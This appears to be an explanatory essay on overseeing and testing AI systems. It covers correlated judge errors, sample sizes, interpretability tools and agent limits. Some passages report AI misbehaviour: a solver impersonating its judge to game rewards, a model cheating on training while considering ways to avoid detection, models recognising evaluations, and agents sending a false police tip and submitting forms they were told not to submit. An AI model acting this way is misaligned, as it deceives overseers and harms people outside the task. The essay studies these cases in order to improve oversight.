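Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge. When a critic trained alongside the solver, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap from the 72.6% peak. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

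The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote ever longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. They tried limits of up to 150 words, which leave less room to explain a subtle error. When they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, which suggests that a weak judge can be hard to persuade of the truth. The researchers do not know whether the benefits will carry over to tasks without a checkable answer.

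### Ten studies that count as one

Suppose an official doesn't want to rely on one report about a dam's safety and gets ten, all written by AI systems and all favourable. Suppose also that each report would miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if half of that 20% comes from an assumption about the local rock that all ten share, they will all miss the danger whenever the assumption is wrong, and the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%.

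Bowkis and colleagues argue that having AI systems study whether their successors are safe could make people overconfident. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model has no hidden goals, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Even if every paper were right about its own results, someone who counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident. Scalable oversight methods don't solve this, because they mostly assume that combining the answers to the parts of a question is straightforward. People share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share their weights and training data.

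Researchers have measured the effect in AI judges. If ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors, *n* judges provide about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, give these figures:

| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
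|---|---|---|
| Ten, from five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each right more than 90% of the time, but they tended to make the same mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. However many judges with equally correlated errors were added, the panel could never be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak models, but on one of their two test sets, a majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate. These studies used short texts, so they don't show how strongly judges' errors would be correlated on whole research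 papers.

### Mistakes that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis and colleagues also expect individual mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. If a model makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would notice 80 of them, successful training could leave the other 20 in work that looks perfect.

AI systems will also make some mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an AI system might name a file "scheming_test.py" when testing whether another model is secretly working against its developers, which would reveal the test to that model. AI systems can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and some AI arguments may use ideas that people can't follow.

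Scientists also make mistakes that go unnoticed at first, and later work usually corrects them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this won't happen in time if a company releases a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment.

### Testing the methods themselves

Carlsmith is more hopeful. His 2025 essay, written before Bowkis and colleagues' paper, addresses much of the same problem. He separates research that experiments can test from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks the first kind should be about as easy to hand over to AI as physics or biology. AI could then do large amounts of it to improve people's methods for judging the second kind.

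He suggests several experiments:

- Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kind of AI help lets those people spot them.
- They could build a simulated society, have models forecast what will happen in it, and run it to see who was right.

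The studies of debate and fact-checking are early examples of this work, and they have shown that giving people evidence without a verdict can help when a verdict would mislead them. Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, so the disagreement is mainly about how far the results will carry over. A method that finds planted mistakes, which somebody had to think of, may still miss mistakes that nobody has imagined. Carlsmith accepts that we don't yet know how far these methods can go, but he points out that they only need to work on research at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier to judge than more advanced research.

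Experiments might also help with shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well AI systems predict sets of events that depend on one another. They also propose having one system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another system can predict the original conclusions from them. The new studies would probably repeat any mistake that all the old ones shared, but reviewers would have far less to read and more time to question each assumption.

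## Deciding how far to trust a skill that nobody can explain

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. When researchers asked some of these nurses how they knew, at first they couldn't say. Hospitals are right to listen to them, but some other experts have hunches that nobody should rely on. Psychologists have a good account of the difference, and most of it also applies to machines.

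### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied how experts' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions usually go right. After several years of working through their disagreements, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition is worth trusting if the environment is regular enough that clues the expert can notice are reliable signs of what happens next, and if the expert has practised in it for a long time with quick and clear feedback.

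The nurses meet both conditions. Infections have early signs, and a nurse who has looked after many sick babies soon learns which ones were infected. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

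Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. In the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's figures showed that the forecasts were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Experts may also be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at a closely related part. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be bad at spotting fraud.

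### The same conditions for a machine

Training can't produce skill at predicting something that the clues don't determine. But a machine can use weaker patterns than people can. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgements with a formula's. The formula did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

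Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since a person who sees the same case twice may judge it differently each time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each of 29 clinicians, to imitate how the clinician told psychotic patients from neurotic ones. On new patients, the models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas in these studies were still often wrong. On a task that is nearly unpredictable, a machine can be more accurate than every expert and still not accurate enough to act on.

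A machine usually gets far more practice than a person, so the second condition mostly depends on the quality of the feedback it gets. A bank that lends only to people its model approves never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and doctors may never learn that a mole they didn't biopsy was cancerous.

People also judge a colleague's ability at one task from his ability at similar ones. A radiologist who reads sharp X-rays well can probably read a slightly blurred one. A network that reads sharp X-rays well might fail on a blurred one, or on a sharp one with an unfamiliar marker in the corner, so testers have to test it on each kind of case separately.

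An AI system's confidence is easier to check than a person's. Engineers can collect all the cases in which the system gave its answer a 90% chance and count how many of those answers were right. If about nine in ten were, they can use its confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. That worked in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, where people did better than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about.

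### A proven record or an explanation

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies people's moods. Careful trials showed that such treatments work, and that was reason enough to use them.

Good explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail,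 although each had a theory behind it. Structural engineers can justify a bridge by explaining it because they know nearly everything that affects whether it will stand. Where less is known, as in most of medicine, a test is better evidence than an explanation.

On this view, hospitals that insist on a program they can understand over a more accurate one will miss illnesses they could have caught.

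In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct.

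People who would trust a system on its track record reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is what it had learned to do. It went wrong only when someone used it to decide who needs care. They conclude that users should test a system on the exact decision it will inform, and then use it for nothing else. This is good advice, but somebody has to notice that the two questions differ, and being able to read the model's weights helped people notice.

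Another objection is that people can learn little from a program's average record about what its failures are like, even when the record is good. A supervisor who knows how trainees go wrong will double-check the difficult cases. But a program, like the skin cancer networks described earlier, may get the difficult cases right and then fail on an easy one because of a ruler or a patch of ink in the picture, so the supervisor will be checking the wrong cases.

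Every copy of a program also has the same failures. If the program misses a patient's cancer, a copy used for a second opinion at another hospital will miss it too. Two radiologists share some blind spots, as do AI judges from different companies, but fewer than two copies do. The advantage of copies is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in all of them at once.

An explanation also helps a doctor who knows something the program may not. If a patient has just come back from a region with a rare infection, the doctor can't sensibly adjust the program's estimate without knowing whether the estimate already accounts for travel.

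Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides found a strong case against unexplained programs that make medical decisions on their own, but not against unexplained medical AI in general. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists made the decisions with the software's help, so that case does not apply to it. A program's track record has to come before any explanation of how it works, because an explanation that sounds right may be false. Explanations are most useful for finding where the track record stops applying.

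### Choosing what to test against

A test needs something to compare the machine's answers with. Later outcomes are the best comparison where they exist, for the same reason they make good labels, provided somebody also follows up the patients whose scans looked normal.

When there are no outcomes to check the machine against, testers can ask several experts, who should work separately and without seeing the machine's answer. Kahneman and Klein note that people become less vigilant once an algorithm is making the decisions. An expert who sees the machine's answer first may just agree with it.

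The experts' disagreements limit what the test can show. On a yes-or-no question, whenever two experts disagree, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 18% of cases, their average error rate is at least 9%, so a perfect machine would agree with them on average at most 91% of the time.

Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If a machine is right a fraction *a* of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, it will agree with her on 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of the cases. A perfect machine would therefore agree with her 90% of the time, and a machine as accurate as she is would agree with her 82% of the time.

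| Machine | Really right | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Very good | 95% | 86% |
| As good as the expert, with different mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Copies the expert, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The machine that copies the expert gets the highest score. Any score above 90% would be a bad sign here, because a machine can only reach it by repeating some of the expert's mistakes. Testers who saw only the score might also think the perfect machine was slightly worse than its teacher.

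Comparing the machine with a majority vote of several experts raises this ceiling, except where the experts all make the same mistake. It is therefore worth first testing the experts on some cases with known outcomes.

Some disagreements are matters of taste. If two editors prefer different stories, neither is wrong, so the tester has to decide whose taste the machine should match.

### How many trials are enough

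A machine that handles 300 test cases without a failure may still fail sometimes, because a machine that rarely fails will often get through 300 cases by luck. If it failed 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make the result less than 5% likely, so they would say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

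In general, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible after *n* trials without a failure solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs one minute to judge each trial.

| To show that the failure rate is below | Trials without a failure | Time for one judge |
|---|---|---|
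| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The last row would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Each failure raises the number of trials needed. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two.

The same formula applies to driving. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. A new driverless car would have to travel about 3/0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without such a crash before its makers could claim, on this evidence alone, that it was safer than a human driver. A company testing for rare, serious failures therefore needs an automatic check, a lot of supervised use, or some way to make each failure less harmful.

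One common mistake, testing versions until one passes, makes these figures look better than they are. If engineers build 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, and test each on 300 fresh cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through without a failure. That version is no better than the rest, so it needs another test on new cases.

The other mistake is to count related cases as independent. If 300 scans come from 30 patients, and the machine tends to get all of one patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 30 trials, and the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 10%.

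The calculation also holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the work the machine will do. It doesn't cover a new type of scanner, a new disease, or people who study the machine to fool it.

### New places, rare groups and altered cases

A random sample can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases, 100 of them from a rare group. If the machine gets 98.4% of the common cases right and 60% of the rare ones, it will score 98.0% overall, and few people would suspect a problem from that score.

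Testers should therefore report results for each group separately and collect extra cases from small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 30,000 people to include 300 from the group. Testers should do the same for new locations. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals instead of disease looked excellent until researchers tested them on each hospital separately.

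Testers can also change one thing about a case and see whether the answer changes. For example, they might add a ruler to 200 photographs of moles. A ruler can't make a mole cancerous, so every diagnosis that changes is a fault. Testers don't need to know which moles are cancerous, only that the ruler is irrelevant, so they can use this kind of test even on tasks that people judge badly. An official who can't evaluate a long safety report could still check whether an AI reviewer gives the same verdict when the same report carries a different company's name.

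They should also make changes that ought to alter the program's answer. If it approves the dam report both before and after somebody inserts an impossible water pressure, it isn't checking the report carefully enough.

These tests have limits too. Somebody has to suspect the ruler before they can test for it, and a clumsy alteration may cause a network to make errors for reasons unrelated to the ruler. A control change, such as adding a patch of plain skin of the same size, helps with the second problem.

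Testing should continue once the machine is in use, because the record slowly goes out of date as the world changes. Every month, an employer can send experts a random sample of the machine's work and include a few cases with known mistakes to check whether the experts are still paying attention.

### What a model's explanations are worth

People can ask a chatbot for its reasons, unlike an X-ray network, but the stated reason may not be the real one. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect even human decision-makers to explain their choices accurately, so it is best to treat an explanation as a guess to test. If a model's stated reason for flagging a mole is the ragged border, testers can smooth the border in the picture and see whether the model still flags the mole.

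Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies read this text to catch misbehaviour. The text is becoming less informative as models get better at solving problems without it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

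Interpretability researchers try to read a network's internal activity. At first they hoped to find a neuron for each concept. When this failed, they looked for combinations of neurons instead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A combination that seemed to stand for God might also respond to any awe-inspiring text. The maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

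Two leading teams have since lowered their aims. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described in December 2025 how Google DeepMind's team had turned from taking models apart completely to solving particular problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Not everyone has given up on the larger goal. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models do have one main function after all. The blogger Zvi thinks this result is important but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon (*I Can See Everything*).

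*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into English. The first part of the tool takes a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, and writes a paragraph about it. The second part estimates the original numbers from the paragraph. Training favours paragraphs that make the estimate accurate, so nobody has to know the right description in advance.

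Researchers have used the tool to find things that the models' output did not show. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a case in which a model cheated on a training task, and the tool's paragraphs about the model's activity mentioned ways to avoid detection. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible.

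A third finding affects every test in this section. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the tool produced text identifying the task as an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. If a model behaves better when a case looks like a test, 300 clean trials are weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Testers can reduce the problem by using real cases from ordinary work and by checking the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the test cases differently.

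Dubach points out that the paragraphs may also contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network that researchers examine. He worries too that if companies reward models for harmless-looking readings, the models could learn to produce such readings whatever else they are doing. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

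A reading of internal activity is therefore most useful as a lead, like a heat map of an X-ray. If it suggests that a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes, testers can change the postcodes and see whether the model's decisions change. Researchers can also test the tool that produces these readings by deliberately training faults into some models and counting how many an investigator finds with and without it. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

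### Limits that the instructions leave out

An agent, which can browse the web, send messages and run programs, has to give good answers and also leave alone what its user would not want it to touch. Users state few of these limits. For example, someone who asks an agent to book a restaurant doesn't add that it mustn't cancel another customer's table to make room. Much of our knowledge of these limits is what Collins calls collective knowledge, and nobody has a full list of them.

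On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its own models during tests and internal use. In the most widely reported case, an agent working through example tasks on web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* explains that the agent's instructions ruled out some actions, such as creating accounts, but didn't mention submitting forms. Most people would know without being told that they shouldn't send the police a false tip.

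In other cases the instructions stated the limit. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which a model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, expecting one more confirmation page. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, and when the copy was unavailable it submitted the real one. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Many of the cases began with a task that was unclear or impossible.

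Training against automatic checks may encourage this, because a model that gets around an obstacle passes and one that stops to report it fails. Anthropic says it is repairing or removing training environments that reward getting around restrictions.

Longer instructions will help with known cases, but as Turing pointed out about rules of conduct, nobody can list every circumstance in advance. It is safer to limit what the agent is able to do by listing the actions it is permitted to take. If that list leaves out submitting forms, the agent can't submit them, and the worst result is usually an unfinished task. The same omission from a list of forbidden actions would let the agent submit them. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its safeguards work. When it tested new safeguards on the reported cases, they blocked every one.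 That is a useful check, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards will handle new ones.

Engineers can also measure whether an agent stops when it should. They can give it tasks that it can't finish without breaking a limit, some with the limit stated and some with it left to common sense, and count how often it stops and asks. These tests should run on copies of websites, where a mistake does no harm. Even 300 tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%, and at a rate of 1% an agent would break a limit 100 times in 10,000 such tasks. People therefore still need to approve actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers. Approving everything else would take too much time, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day will stop reading them.

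Someone also has to look at what the agents did. The police received the false tip on 18 July and marked it as spam, but according to the department, Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September.

### Matching the oversight to the task

How much checking a machine needs depends mostly on who or what can detect its failures, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the damage. One job may belong in several rows of this table. For example, a coding agent with access to customers' data needs the precautions for both partial checks and agents.

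| Kind of task | Example | What to rely on | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic check covers everything that matters | A formal proof | The checker | Read the statement that the proof is supposed to establish |
| An automatic check covers part of it | A program with a test suite | Tests that the model can't see | Review the code for what the tests leave out |
| People can see failures at once, and failures are cheap | Folding laundry | A random sample of the work | Keep sampling, and step in when the failure rate rises |
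| Outcomes show failures, but late | Reading breast scans | A trial against current practice, with results for each group | Make the decision with the machine's help, and follow up the cases it cleared |
| Experts differ because their tastes do | Choosing short stories | The past choices of the person whose taste counts | Make the final choice from a shortlist, and sometimes read the rejects |
| The machine acts on the world | An agent with email and a web browser | Narrow permissions and a full log | Approve what can't be undone, and read the log promptly |
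| Nobody can reliably judge the result | Deciding whether a new AI system is safe | Several kinds of evidence that don't share assumptions | Keep the decision, test the methods on problems that people have since solved, and start with uses where a mistake is recoverable |
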